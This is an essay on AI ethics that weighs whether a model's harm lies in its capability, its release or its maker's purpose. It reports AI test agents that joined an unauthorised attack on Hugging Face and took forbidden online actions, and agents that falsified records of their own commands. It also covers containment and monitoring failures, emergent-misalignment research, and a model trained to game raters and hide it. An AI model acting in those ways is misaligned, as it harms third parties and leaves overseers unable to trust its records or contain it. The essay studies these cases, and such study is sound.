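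The evidence for Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is mixed. OpenAI did not train its agents to attack Hugging Face, yet hundreds of them joined in, although some had noted in their reasoning that the attack was probably outside their task. This fits the claim that training can produce behaviour nobody chose. But the agents were trying to pass a test, and Greenblatt reports that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Nothing they did suggests that they wanted to get rid of us, so the incident gives little support to the claim that AI would kill everyone.

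Breakthrough Journal argues that anyone who predicts catastrophe should be able to describe how it would happen, and that most new risks will probably turn out much like old ones. Yudkowsky and Soares often reply that a chess beginner can't predict which moves a grandmaster will play but can be confident of losing. That is a reasonable answer once we know that we face such a superior opponent. Sceptics doubt that current methods will produce an AI that far ahead of us, and that it would try to defeat us.

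### Whether developers can contain what they build

Developers who continue to build powerful models rely on containment. Anthropic acknowledges that testing models without their usual safeguards is safe only if the test is properly contained, and in 2026 some tests were not. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warnings or failed to act on them. An internal team saw forbidden internet access in late May. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI investigated, made repairs and resumed its tests three days later. It noticed the later intrusions only on 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended.

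People could have acted on those warnings, so the episode doesn't prove that containment is impossible. OpenAI now plans to isolate its tests better, restrict internet access further and monitor models' written reasoning. But monitoring depends on accurate records, and METR found that agents had falsified the record of some of their own commands in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. These attempts were small and obvious, but more capable models might improve on them.

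Containment also has to work nearly every time. If a control stops 99.9% of attempts to get past it, and 1,200 agents each make one independent attempt, the chance that at least one gets through is about 70%. If the agents can talk to each other, as OpenAI's could, the others may then get through too.

Perfect isolation would also make tests less informative, because a model that can't reach the internet can't show what it would do there. Testers sometimes accept the risk of giving a model access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a test in which AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online.

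Better containment is a good response to the danger from models like these, because their escapes have so far done limited damage and developers have learned from them what to repair. Yudkowsky and Soares think the repairs will fail the first time they matter, so better containment is a weaker response to their argument.

### What stopping would cost

A halt would also delay any good the models would do. Suppose more powerful AI would save ten million lives a year through better medicine, and a halt delays this by ten years. Then 100 million people would die whom AI could have saved. In a world of eight billion people, the halt would still be worth it if it lowered the chance that AI kills everyone by more than 1.25 percentage points, even if we ignore future generations.

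Yudkowsky and Soares think that chance is close to 100%, so the benefits lost to a halt hardly matter to them. Someone who puts it at 0.1% would consider the same halt a disaster, because even removing the risk entirely would save only eight million lives in expectation. They disagree about the benefits mostly because they disagree about the risk. For danger on the scale of the July attack, in which nobody died, the benefits count for much more, and a total halt is hard to justify.

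Stopping would also make some dangers harder to understand. Anthropic says developers test models before release because they don't yet know what the models can do. METR's investigators learned how agents organise themselves by studying about 1,300 transcripts from the attack, and they could not have done this if nobody had built the agents. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". One of the investigators agreed in a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, but added that it might be the last one we get.

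The need to study models justifies building them only as long as people can survive what goes wrong, and it doesn't justify building every model a developer wants. WHO requires laboratories to get approval for each research project that uses live smallpox virus, so scientists have to explain why a safer substitute won't do. A developer could likewise explain which questions it can't answer with the models it already has. For example, researchers could probably learn a good deal about why isolated agents start to cooperate by studying the model OpenAI has already quarantined.

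## Whether the maker's purpose is part of what the model is

The disputes over releasing, containing and halting powerful models are about the damage those models could do, whatever they were built for. On the purpose view, what a model was built for matters too. If a gang trains a model to cut off a town's water, the model seems bad in a way that a general assistant with the same skill does not. That can be right only if a purpose can belong to a thing as well as to its maker. Philosophers of technology have long disputed whether it can, mostly using bridges, guns and knives as examples.

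### Whether tools are neutral

Many people think that tools are morally neutral and that only their uses are good or bad. Joseph Pitt's *Guns Don't Kill, People Kill* (2014) is one of the few full defences of this position. According to Boaz Miller's reconstruction in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, Pitt argues that if an artefact (a thing people make to do some job) contained values in any interesting sense, we could find them by examining it, but we can't. He concludes that artefacts contain no values, except in the trivial sense that their designers had to make value judgements.

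Pitt discusses Langdon Winner's 1980 claim that the planner Robert Moses wanted to keep Black New Yorkers, who relied on public transport, away from Long Island's beaches, and so made the bridges over the parkways too low for buses. Historians dispute the story, but Pitt's point doesn't depend on it. He finds only bricks, stones and pavement on the road itself, and he asks where the racism is on the blueprint. The blueprint gives the height of the bridge and the depth of the roadbed, and he sees no principled reason to call one a value and the other just a measurement.

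A weights file suits his argument even better, because it holds billions of numbers and nobody could pick out a malicious one.

Miller replies that values can be present even when they are hard to see. Some cities put bars across benches to stop homeless people from sleeping on them, and the bars work partly because most people never notice what they are for. He also proposes that an artefact embodies a value if its function is value-laden, if it needs certain physical features to perform that function well, and if nothing else would reasonably justify those features. He draws on Eric Katz's study of the furnaces in Nazi death camps, which had extra chambers to burn bodies faster and did not keep each person's ashes separate. An ordinary crematorium would have no reason to use such a furnace.

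By Miller's test, GLM-5.3 doesn't embody an attacker's aims. Z.ai trained it to find security flaws, but defenders need that skill too, so the training has another reasonable justification. It would be much harder to justify a model that contained detailed information about one town's pumping station and could only be used to wreck it, but few dangerous models are that specialised.

Miller thinks embodied values matter because artefacts last. If Winner was right, Moses's bridges kept blocking buses long after most Americans had turned against segregation. Published weights may last as long as the bridges, though the refusals a developer trains into them may not.

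Sybren Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, agrees that Pitt is wrong but finds Miller's reasons unconvincing, because somebody could still find a value that most people overlook. For example, a person who can't program won't learn from Twitter's code whether it promotes the owner's posts, but a programmer might. Heyndels thinks Pitt's real mistake is to treat artefacts as mere physical objects. A car, unlike a boulder, can malfunction because it has a function, which a list of its physical properties would leave out. Researchers can also discover what an artefact's function is. Historians have treated what Moses intended as an empirical question, and after examining the evidence, some have concluded that Winner got it wrong.

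Similar research is possible for models, since investigators could read a developer's training data and internal messages. This is a good answer to Pitt, but it only shows that a complete description of a model would include its purpose. A complete description would also include the date training finished, which makes no difference to what the model does.

### Intended, embodied and realised value

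In *Can technology embody values?*, Kroes and van de Poel (2014) try to specify when a purpose becomes part of an artefact. They distinguish the value designers intend, the value the artefact embodies, and the value people realise by using it. On their account, an artefact embodies a value if its designed properties can contribute to that value in suitable circumstances, and can do so because people designed it for that value.

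A sea dike meets this condition. It embodies safety because engineers designed it to protect people from floods and its design enables it to do so. If an exceptional storm sends water over the top, the dike fails to realise safety that day, but it still embodies it. A bread knife can kill, but its designers made it for cutting bread, so it doesn't embody killing even when someone uses it to murder. The designers of a badly designed pacemaker meant it to keep patients well, but it can't, so it doesn't embody well-being.

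A general model that can help with attacks but nobody designed for them is like the bread knife. The table applies the condition to this model and three others.

| Model | Designed for sabotage? | Able to help with it? | Embodies sabotage? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A gang's working model, which it never runs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nothing happens |
| A gang's model whose training failed | Yes | No | No | Nothing happens |
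| A waterworks firm's model, which only engineers use | No | Yes | No | Engineers repair pumps |
| A general assistant, which a saboteur uses | No | Yes | No | A town loses its water |

Only one model embodies sabotage, and all the harm comes from a different one. We may still learn something about a model from the value it embodies, but that value is a poor predictor of the harm people will do with the model.

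The three kinds of value only roughly match the three views of what makes a model harmful. Intended value corresponds to the purpose view, embodied value to the capability view because it requires a capability, and realised value to the release view because release gives many more people the chance to realise a value, good or bad. But embodied value also requires a purpose, so it excludes dangerous skills that nobody intended, which matter a great deal on the capability view. Value can also be realised without release, as when OpenAI's agents did damage while the company was still testing them, and a published model realises no value if nobody downloads it.

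It is also unclear which of a designer's purposes should count. The drug-discovery researchers made their model favour toxic molecules to warn other scientists about misuse. Kroes and van de Poel's treatment of knives suggests that the immediate purpose counts. Cutting bread may help keep people healthy, but Kroes and van de Poel don't think a knife embodies health, because health isn't part of its function. By the same reasoning, the researchers' model was for finding poisons, even if their further aim was good.

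Some artefacts regularly do harm that nobody intended. In 2009, users showed that an HP camera followed a white woman's face as she moved but not a Black man's. Heyndels thinks such an artefact goes against the value of fairness, even if its designers had no bad intentions, because it contributes to a pattern of inequality. If that is right, a general model that regularly helped attackers could also be bad in itself. But it would then be bad because of its effects, whether or not its maker intended them.

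### Klenk's objections

Michael Klenk, another philosopher of technology, thinks we shouldn't look to the designer's intentions to determine an artefact's value. In *Artifacts and affordances*, Fabio Tollon (2021) sets out Klenk's objections and largely accepts them.

Klenk objects that intentions are hard to know because we can't observe them and have to infer them from the artefact or from what the designers wrote. But different intentions can lead to the same design. A developer might train a model to find security flaws in order to protect its customers, win a benchmark or please an army. It may publish its aims, but it has an incentive to make them sound good. Large models also have hundreds of makers, who may not all want the same thing.

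The maker's purpose may still be part of what an artefact is, since a thing can have properties that nobody discovers. Not knowing the purpose is a bigger problem for someone who has to decide whether to install a model and can't wait for historians to settle what its makers wanted.

He also objects that if designers' intentions fix an artefact's value, later use can't change that value, because the intentions lie in the past. At most, the artefact loses its value by ceasing to work. Yet people often adapt things to new purposes. People have used dynamite to kill, though by most accounts Alfred Nobel didn't intend it for that. Heyndels answers by counting users' intentions as well as the designer's, so something designed for a bad purpose can come to embody a different value if most people then use it for good ones.

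Heyndels's reply works well enough for dynamite, but for models it gives too much weight to what most users do. If 99% of a model's users wanted help with their homework and 1% used it for fraud, the model's value would on that view be mostly educational, even if the fraud did far more harm than the homework help did good.

A defender of Kroes and van de Poel could say that people redesign artefacts. Someone who retrains an open-weight model to remove its refusals has changed the weights, so we can treat the result as a new artefact with a new maker and a new purpose. This defence doesn't cover a criminal who only writes a prompt, because the weights stay the same. The defender might add that an artefact includes a plan for using it, and that publishing the prompt gives the model a new plan. But then the same weights can embody several values at once, depending on whose plan we consider.

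Klenk's remaining objection concerns copies. In Tollon's version, an engineer designs an artefact and records her intentions. Another engineer finds it, makes a physically identical one for a very different purpose, and records his intentions. On Kroes and van de Poel's account, we would have to decide whose intentions count before we could say what either artefact embodies, and Klenk doesn't think their account gives us a way to decide.

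### Two identical files

Files, unlike bridges and knives, are often copied perfectly. Suppose a criminal trains a model to find ways of cutting off a town's water, and a university safety team trains one to find the same weaknesses so that the team can warn the waterworks. By an unlikely coincidence, both use the same code, data and random starting values, and produce identical files. Under Kroes and van de Poel's condition, the criminal's file embodies sabotage and the safety team's embodies protection.

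Now suppose a courier carrying both files on unlabelled drives mixes them up. No test could distinguish them. If the criminal receives the safety team's copy, the town is in exactly as much danger as if the criminal had received the original. Perfect duplicates share all their intrinsic properties, so the maker's purpose isn't intrinsic to the weights.

The maker's purpose is still useful evidence when we know little about a file. If the police seize a criminal's model, they have reason to suspect hidden behaviour that ordinary tests would miss. But once they learn that the safety team's file is identical, they know any hidden behaviour is in both. Knowing who made which file then gives them no further evidence about what either will do.

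A defender of the purpose view can accept all this and reply that a thing's value depends on more than its danger, and often on its history. A widow might refuse to swap her wedding ring for an exact copy, and a perfect forgery of a banknote is still a forgery. Someone might likewise refuse to use the criminal's file, even after learning that the safety team had made an identical one. The refusal makes sense in the way that disgust at a thumbscrew does, and Klenk's objection about copies doesn't show that it is mistaken.

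This attitude is harder to keep up towards files than towards rings. The widow has one ring, whereas a computer has to copy a model's weights into its memory before running them. If the criminal and the safety team each published their file, thousands of indistinguishable copies would soon circulate, and anyone who cared about their origin would have to trace each copy's history.

### Judging a model by what it lets people do

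Klenk's alternative uses the psychologist James Gibson's idea of an affordance, which is something that an object lets someone do. A chair affords sitting to an adult, but not to a baby who can't climb onto it. According to Klenk, an artefact embodies a value when it gives certain people in certain circumstances an ability that we have reason to welcome or oppose. On this view, an assault rifle is bad because it makes killing easy, whatever its designer wanted and even if nobody ever fires it.

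This account avoids all three objections. We can test what an artefact lets people do without knowing anyone's intentions. The artefact's value can change when its users or circumstances change. Two identical files have the same value as long as the same people can use them in the same circumstances.

Combining the capability and release views means judging a model by what it enables people to do and who can use it. A model on a company's servers gives an ability to the company's staff, and publishing the weights gives it to anyone with enough hardware. On this view, the maker's purpose matters only as a clue to what the model can do.

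One problem with the account is that almost any artefact, even a spoon, can be used to do something terrible. Klenk therefore concentrates on what normal people can do with an artefact in normal circumstances, but he acknowledges that nobody has a precise definition of "normal". This is a serious gap for a general-purpose model, which millions of people may use to write letters and computer programs. Counting only these normal users would leave out saboteurs, the people we are most worried about, but counting everyone would mean that the model embodies nearly every value.

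Tollon tries to make the account more precise by grading affordances by how strongly they invite an action. A glass of water lets anyone drink, but it invites only people who are thirsty. An AK-47 and a small handgun both let people use lethal force, but Tollon thinks the rifle invites it more strongly. Grading also helps with models, since a model that would need hundreds of attempts at a hard hacking puzzle, as OpenAI estimated for gpt-oss, invites hacking much less than one that succeeds on the first.

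Tollon explains the difference between the guns partly by their designers' aims, since engineers made the AK-47 to be as lethal as possible and may have made the handgun only for self-defence. Those aims explain why the guns differ, but one is more dangerous because of the differences themselves, whatever the reason for them. A rifle designed for target practice would make killing just as easy as an AK-47 does if it turned out to be just as lethal.

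The affordance account also fits some moral reactions badly. Miller imagines that most of the population has turned into flesh-eating zombies and that the survivors are considering building death camps to deal with them. He thinks the camps would still be evil because of what people designed such camps to do. On Klenk's account, their moral significance depends on what they would enable in these circumstances, and we might have reason to welcome that. People who share Miller's reaction will think Klenk has left out what is worst about a death camp, though those who don't share it will probably also be unmoved by the example of the thumbscrew in a museum case.

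### A purpose written into the training data

A maker's purpose can also matter by changing what the maker produces. A gang that wants to attack pumps will choose different training data from a firm that wants to repair them, and will probably end up with a different model. Because language models learn from text, their training data can even state a purpose.

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on about 6,000 programming examples. In each one, a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. The examples covered only programming, but the retrained model also behaved badly on other subjects. It gave dangerous advice and wrote that AI should enslave humans. About 20% of its answers to a selected set of questions were misaligned in this way, compared with none of the original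 model's. The researchers found a similar effect in other models, including one from the Chinese company Alibaba. *Nature* published a later version of the work in early 2026.

The most important comparison for the purpose view used the same insecure code but changed the user's request to say that the code was for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on computer security. Models trained on these examples did not become broadly misaligned, so the stated purpose made the difference.

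The purpose that made the difference was in the training text. The researchers' own purpose, to study how training can go wrong, was the same throughout, so the result doesn't prove that a maker's purpose can get into the weights. They got the worse-behaved model when they used the unexplained examples, and a criminal who used the classroom examples would have got the better-behaved one. As with the two identical files, the maker's intentions affect the model only through what the maker does in training.

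*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) offers an explanation for the classroom result. Inoculation means training a model on examples with an added instruction that calls for an unwanted trait, so that the model shows less of the trait without the instruction. The idea is that the instruction already accounts for the bad examples, so training changes the model's general behaviour less. Two findings support this. The classroom models still wrote insecure code about as often as models trained on the original examples. They also gave no misaligned answers under the default instructions, but gave them a small fraction of the time when the researchers first told them "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity".

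Giving a model an openly malicious purpose in training can have much the same effect as giving it an innocent one. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a version of GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code, with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in every example. Earlier research had found that this instruction made models less misaligned on standard tests. But the misalignment returned when the researchers used prompts connected with the training, such as telling the model that it writes insecure code. The same prompts did not produce misalignment in the original GPT-4.1 or in a version trained on secure code.

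These results are evidence against the simple idea that a model inherits its purpose from its training text. If it did, the "evil assistant" instruction should have made things worse. Inoculation explains the results better, but it is still a hypothesis, and the experiments don't show how the effect works inside the model.

The experiments also concern how a model tends to behave, which is different from what it can do. A saboteur who wants insecure code can get it about as easily from the classroom model as from the misaligned one. The difference between the models matters more to people with no bad intentions, such as a waterworks engineer who asks the misaligned model an ordinary question and gets harmful advice. A test that measures only what a skilled attacker could get out of the two models might rate them equally dangerous.

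An engineer choosing between models would therefore learn more from the training data, and from tests with prompts that resemble it, than from the developer's account of its aims. Whether the developer deserves praise or blame for those aims is a separate question. Standard tests alone could be misleading. A waterworks might install the classroom model after it passed them all, use it to teach staff about cybersecurity, and begin each lesson with the sentence that brings back some of the bad answers.

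## Whether a declared purpose excuses or condemns the maker

A developer's aims matter more for judging the developer's blame than for judging the model's danger, but outsiders mostly have to rely on what the developer says those aims were. In 2022 a machine-learning engineer called his own model "the most horrible model on the internet" and said he had made it as a prank. AI researchers disagreed about how much that explanation excused him.

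### GPT-4chan

Yannic Kilcher makes YouTube videos that explain AI research. He fine-tuned GPT-J, an open-weight language model, on posts from /pol/, the "politically incorrect" board of 4chan, where users post a great deal of racist, antisemitic and misogynist material. Mellor (2022), in *‘This breaches every principle of human research ethics’*, reports that the training set contained 134.5 million posts from three and a half years.

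Kilcher then let the model, GPT-4chan, post on the board without disclosing that it was a bot. According to The Next Web, one bot ran for 48 hours and nine others joined it for the last 24, when they wrote more than a tenth of all the posts on /pol/. Some users suspected government agents. The best clue was the large number of empty replies. The model had learned from people who posted only a picture, but it couldn't post pictures itself. Kilcher improved the bots and ran them for another day, which brought the total to more than 30,000 posts in 7,000 threads.

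On 3 June he published a video about the project and put the weights on Hugging Face. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) notes that visitors could download them with a single click. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, disapproved of the bots but at first left the model up, provided that it carried warnings and the online demo stayed off. The company soon restricted access and then blocked it. By then people had downloaded the model more than 1,400 times, according to Andrey Kurenkov in The Gradient (2022), and others were sharing copies elsewhere.

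A Hugging Face employee explained in *Conditions for availability* that the company had found no licence or access procedure that would ensure people used the model only for research. This reason concerns how other people would use the model, so it would have applied even if Kilcher had been an earnest researcher.

### The demand for one concrete harm

In Vice's *AI Trained on 4Chan Becomes ‘Hate Speech Machine’* (2022), Kilcher called the project "a prank and light-hearted trolling" and complained that his critics talked about harm without naming any. On Hugging Face he asked for one instance of harm caused by the model's availability that would not have been possible with GPT-J, the older GPT-2 or a list of swear words.

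This demand combines the question of whether the model has already hurt someone with the question of whether it is dangerous. Most of the critics were worried about the danger. Os Keyes, a doctoral student at the University of Washington, told Vice that if you threw gas-station cards over a prison wall, nobody would have to wait for a parolee to start fires before calling it stupid.

Harm from hateful posts is also hard to trace. One researcher compared it to the harm from passive smoking, which builds up over many small exposures. Suppose each of the 30,000 posts had a one in 100,000 chance of pushing some reader towards violence. The chance that at least one post did so would be about 26%, and probably nobody could say which. So if nobody can identify a victim within a week, that is only weak evidence that there were none, though it doesn't suggest that there were any.

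A better question is whether GPT-4chan added any risk beyond that of existing tools. GPT-J and the 4chan posts were both public, so a competent programmer could have repeated the training. Kilcher also withheld the code that ran the bots, which he described as the hard part of the engineering (The Verge's *YouTuber trains AI bot on 4chan’s pile o’ bile with entirely predictable results* (2022)). Kurenkov replied that the finished model still saved would-be harassers several steps. Kilcher granted that the effect was not exactly zero but doubted that it was significant, and neither of them measured it.

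Kathryn Cramer, a graduate student, came closest to measuring the model's toxicity. In *Decision to Post*, the discussion she opened on the model's page, she described giving the demo four harmless tweets and getting offensive replies to three. One reply was a racial slur, and another turned a sentence about climate change into an antisemitic conspiracy theory. She inferred that perhaps 20,000 of the bots' posts were toxic. Her test can't support that figure, because three out of four is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about a fifth to nearly all, and the bots were replying to 4chan threads instead of tweets. It does show that the model would bring /pol/'s language into unrelated conversations. This weakens Kilcher's defence that nobody on /pol/ would notice the difference, since people who downloaded the weights could use them anywhere.

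### What the condemnation letter condemned

On 21 June Percy Liang and Rob Reich, a computer scientist and a political scientist at Stanford, circulated a letter condemning Kilcher's deployment of GPT-4chan. It had 360 signatures by 5 July. The letter did not condemn the model's creation, though AI Business' *AI community condemns YouTuber’s language model prank* reported that the signatories did. Liang and Reich accepted that someone could reasonably train a model on toxic speech, for example to detect or understand it. They objected that Kilcher had used his model to deceptively post tens of thousands of hateful messages, and they found no reasonable purpose that would justify this.

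The letter therefore relied on both purpose and release. If Kilcher had trained the model as a joke but kept it on his own computer, the letter would give little ground for censuring him. If a university team had secretly posted the same 30,000 messages to study how people detect bots, many signatories would surely still have objected. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and AI safety researcher, said that no ethics board would have approved such an experiment on people who had not consented, many of them probably teenagers. So the main offence was putting the model among unsuspecting people, and Kilcher had no serious purpose that might have weighed against it.

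"Release" here could mean running the bots or publishing the weights, though. Liang and Reich wrote mostly about the bots, which gave 4chan's users the model's output but not the model. They mentioned the release of the weights without judging it separately. Oakden-Rayner was clearer about access to the model. She saw nothing wrong with making and testing it, but thought researchers should have to register and describe their project before getting access. Medical researchers often share sensitive data on those terms.

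Some critics of Kilcher's actions also objected to the letter. Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?* quotes Dustin Tran, a Google Brain researcher who opposed unrestricted deployment but thought that a mass condemnation of one independent researcher "smells of unnecessary pitchfork behaviour". Vee (2022), in *Automated Trolling*, questions whether there is an "AI community" that could have shared norms. A few hundred people at well-known institutions were addressing thousands or even millions of hobbyists who had never agreed to their rules. She also asks who else might share responsibility, including the researchers who published the 4chan posts, the platform that hosted the model and the anonymous users who wrote the posts.

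Tran's complaint is about whether the punishment was fair, and someone could accept it and still think Kilcher acted wrongly. Vee's question is harder to answer. The researchers who collected the posts had also published hateful material for anyone to download. They differed from Kilcher in their stated purpose, which was to help people study 4chan, but also in that they hadn't run bots on people who thought they were talking to other people. The second difference doesn't depend on anyone's stated aims. If stated purpose were the only difference, Kilcher could have escaped censure by claiming a more respectable one.

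### Whether intentions can make an act wrong

Philosophers disagree about whether a bad intention can make an otherwise permissible act wrong. Judith Jarvis Thomson thought it usually can't. In "Self-Defense" (1991), she imagines a wartime pilot who asks whether he may bomb a munitions factory near a children's hospital. She thinks it would be absurd to reply that he may if he aims at the factory but not if he aims at the children. In her view, he needs to know how many people will die and how much the factory matters, and his intentions are relevant only to judging his character.

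T. M. Scanlon reaches a similar conclusion in *Moral Dimensions* (2008) and explains why the opposite view is tempting. We use a moral principle both to decide what to do and to criticise how somebody else decided. A person may do something permissible for a terrible reason, and it is easy to mistake our criticism of the reasoning for a verdict on the act. Scanlon allows exceptions, such as when people are entitled to count on a certain attitude from someone, as friends are.

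Defenders of the doctrine of double effect take the other side, holding that causing harm as an end or a means is harder to justify than causing the same harm as a foreseen side effect. In his 1989 defence of the doctrine, Warren Quinn shifted the emphasis from harm to involvement. In his version, the worse kind of agency is deliberately involving people in order to gain from their involvement, when they suffer as a result. A bomber who kills civilians to frighten their government uses them in this way, but one who bombs a factory and foresees that neighbours will die does not, because their presence doesn't help him. Quinn thought people have a claim not to be made to serve purposes they haven't agreed to.

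Quinn's version fits the 4chan bots well. Kilcher said he meant no harm, and perhaps he didn't, but his prank required real users to argue with the bots and be fooled by them. If the posts hurt any of those users, Quinn would count that as harm to people Kilcher had used, even without malice. The project didn't require anyone to harass people with the weights, which were downloaded 1,400 times, so any such harassment would be a side effect that Kilcher would have to justify as a risk.

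Suppose Vera and Martin each publish a model that finds flaws in water pump software. They upload identical weights at the same moment, with identical notes. Vera wants saboteurs to use the model to cut off a town's water, while Martin wants engineering students to study the flaws.

For Thomson and Scanlon, both releases are permissible or neither is, because the same people get the same file and the towns face the same risk. Vera is a much worse person than Martin. A defender of double effect would say that her act is also harder to justify than his, because she intends the towns to lose water while he at most foresees it. If the benefits only just outweigh the risk, his release might be permissible and hers wrong.

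Suppose the benefits outweigh the risk because engineers will repair far more pumps than saboteurs will break. If Vera's release is wrong, it seems we should want her to keep the file to herself. Yet the towns are better off if she publishes, and nobody who cared about their water would stop her. Someone who thinks the release is wrong can reply that an act may be wrong for the person doing it without giving others a reason to prevent it. That is consistent, but then the wrongness doesn't help anyone decide whether to allow the release. For that decision, Thomson and Scanlon seem to me to have the better argument. Quinn's view is more persuasive about people whom a maker uses directly, as Kilcher used the forum's members.

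The example also leaves out what happens afterwards. Someone who wants sabotage will probably answer a saboteur's questions and ignore a warning from a waterworks. Scanlon accepts that intentions matter as a guide to what a person will do later.

### Purpose as evidence of what the maker will do

A stated purpose can help predict whether a maker will fix faults, help attackers or publish something worse, but it is weak evidence when malicious makers are about as likely to state it as well-meaning ones. Suppose 5% of the people who publish a certain kind of model want others to misuse it. If 95% of the well-meaning makers and 90% of the malicious ones write "for research only", those words lower the chance that a maker is malicious from 5% to about 4.7%.

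Conduct that would hinder a bad aim is better evidence of a maker's intent than a declared purpose. As a hypothetical example, suppose 5% of makers are malicious. Suppose also that 60% of well-meaning makers check applications before giving anyone the weights, but only 5% of malicious ones do, since checking keeps out the users they want. The chance of malice is then about 0.4% for a maker who checks and about 11% for one who doesn't, so most makers who don't check are still well-meaning.

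Kilcher's conduct provides evidence both for and against him. The model card, the note that accompanies a published model, strongly advised against real-world deployment without strict limits. The Algorithmic Bridge quotes his video as saying that the model "isn't ready to be deployed anywhere", although he had already deployed it on 4chan. In his favour, he contacted Hugging Face a few weeks before the release, withheld the bot code and later accepted any access conditions the company wanted. He told The Verge that he would probably spend his time on more positive projects. That was easy to say in the middle of a scandal, and only his later projects could corroborate it.

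Training data are also useful evidence, but a maker who trains on 4chan might want either to generate abuse or to detect it. A detector would normally come with labelled examples and tests of how much abuse it catches. Kilcher's scientific result was instead that GPT-4chan scored better than GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Kurenkov points out that all these models did worse than random guessing on the multiple-choice version, so GPT-4chan may have improved by forgetting things. Vee thinks that exposing such a weak test was a legitimate contribution to research. Even if she is right, publishing the scores would have been enough to expose it, and other researchers could have asked Kilcher for the weights to check the results.

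### Purpose as an invitation to users

Declaring a purpose also tells other people what to do with a model, which can make a release more dangerous by changing who downloads it. Sincerity matters much less here. If Vera advertises her model as a tool for sabotage, saboteurs will come whether she means it or only wants attention. A purpose she kept secret would not attract them.

A warning in a model card does little when the model's publicity is more prominent. More than 140,000 people had watched Kilcher's video by mid-June, and they heard the model called the worst AI ever before they could read any model card. Kurenkov thinks that academics clearly did not account for all 1,400 downloads. He offers no evidence about who did, but a popular video is an odd way to reach only researchers. *GPT4chan Series Release*, by v2ray, later introduced two models in the same style, trained on other 4chan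 boards. It too said the models should be used only for research, and it added that talking to an imitation of 4chan was fun. Anyone could download them, so the notice depended entirely on users' goodwill.

Where a model is advertised, who can get it and what the examples show all help indicate whom the maker is inviting to use it. Safeguards are evidence too, since a notice that forbids harassment means more if the service also refuses to write it. A maker can't enforce much when the weights are downloadable, so the choice between open download and vetted access is then the best evidence of whom the model is for.

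### Purpose as a ground of blame

Blame depends on the maker's actual purpose, and a declared purpose matters mainly because it may reveal the actual one. People usually describe their own motives generously, especially after a complaint. An admission of a bad motive is more believable, unless the speaker gains something by making it.

When Kilcher called his project a prank, he was denying that he wanted to hurt anyone, which counts in his favour if it's true. But amusement justifies much less risk to other people than medical research does, so calling it a prank also weakens any claim that the benefits were worth the risk. Similarly, a driver who speeds for fun may not want to hurt anyone, but he has a worse excuse than one who is taking a patient to hospital.

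He also told Vice that he had posted the model so that others could reproduce his results. What he and his collaborators wrote before the criticism began is better evidence of his motives than either statement. Kurenkov read the project's public chat channel and found that they had first planned a scientific paper on whether the bots could pass as human. They had expected a hostile reaction to some extent, but in about three months of work nobody had discussed possible harms in writing. Kurenkov acknowledges that they might have done so in voice calls. If they didn't, the most plausible charge is that they were careless about other people and took some pleasure in provoking them. Kilcher's tweet that "AI Ethics people" were just angry because he had tricked them fits that charge better than it fits a wish to spread hatred.

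A good purpose can also fail to excuse the maker. If the waterworks firm had published its pump model without paying a laboratory to check it, the firm would have been negligent, even though its wish to help small waterworks would have been just as sincere. In judging blame, the main corroboration of a good purpose is therefore care taken in advance, such as testing, asking people who might object, or choosing a narrower release when that would serve the purpose equally well.

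### Models trained to misbehave for research

Safety researchers regularly train models to behave badly so they can study the behaviour before it appears by accident in a more powerful model. They call the results model organisms, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists breed for study. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement to take up extreme sports. Like the models that Betley and colleagues had trained on insecure code, these gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They did so up to 40% of the time, and 99% of their answers were coherent. One had only half a billion weights, small enough to run on an ordinary laptop.

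The researchers published the models, data and code because they wanted to give others better tools for studying this effect, since earlier examples were large and often incoherent. Their conduct supports this, as small models are convenient for studying internals and of little use to criminals. They also put the training data in a password-protected archive and printed the password in the instructions, which keeps the data away from programs that collect text for training new models but hardly inconveniences a person.

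Anyone can download the models without applying for access, so the researchers' purpose doesn't limit what others do with them. The release is defensible mainly because the models add so little to what people can already do. A swindler who wants terrible financial advice, for example, can write it himself. The danger is that somebody installs one of these models without realising what it is, and a clear name and description are a reasonable precaution against that.

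Anthropic kept the weights of a comparable model private. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes training a version of Claude to exploit errors in the automatic raters that score models during training, and to conceal this. Four teams then tried to find out what was wrong with the model. The three that had the weights and training data succeeded, and the one that could only send the model questions failed. Because the model was a version of Claude, publishing it would have given away a commercial product, whatever its risks. Later that year, researchers trained a similar model from Meta's open-weight Llama and published it so that outsiders could practise auditing it too.

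The result of that exercise is a good argument for giving researchers access to weights, because asking questions was not enough, but it is not an argument for giving everyone access. The drug researchers whose model proposed nerve agents also had a respectable purpose, and they released neither the model nor the molecules. A research purpose may justify making both kinds of model, but the case for publishing them depends on what a stranger could do with them.

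### Models sold for crime

In July 2023 the security company SlashNext described WormGPT, a chatbot that its seller advertised on a hacking forum as an unrestricted alternative to ChatGPT. SlashNext had it write an email pressuring an employee to pay a false invoice, and found the result disturbingly persuasive. The seller reportedly built it on GPT-J, the model Kilcher had also started from.

The advertisement was a strong invitation to criminals, since it appeared where they shop and named uses that appealed to them. It also made the seller easier to blame, because someone who offers criminals help with crime can't claim ignorance of what his customers want. Kilcher, by contrast, could say he didn't know who would download his model or why.

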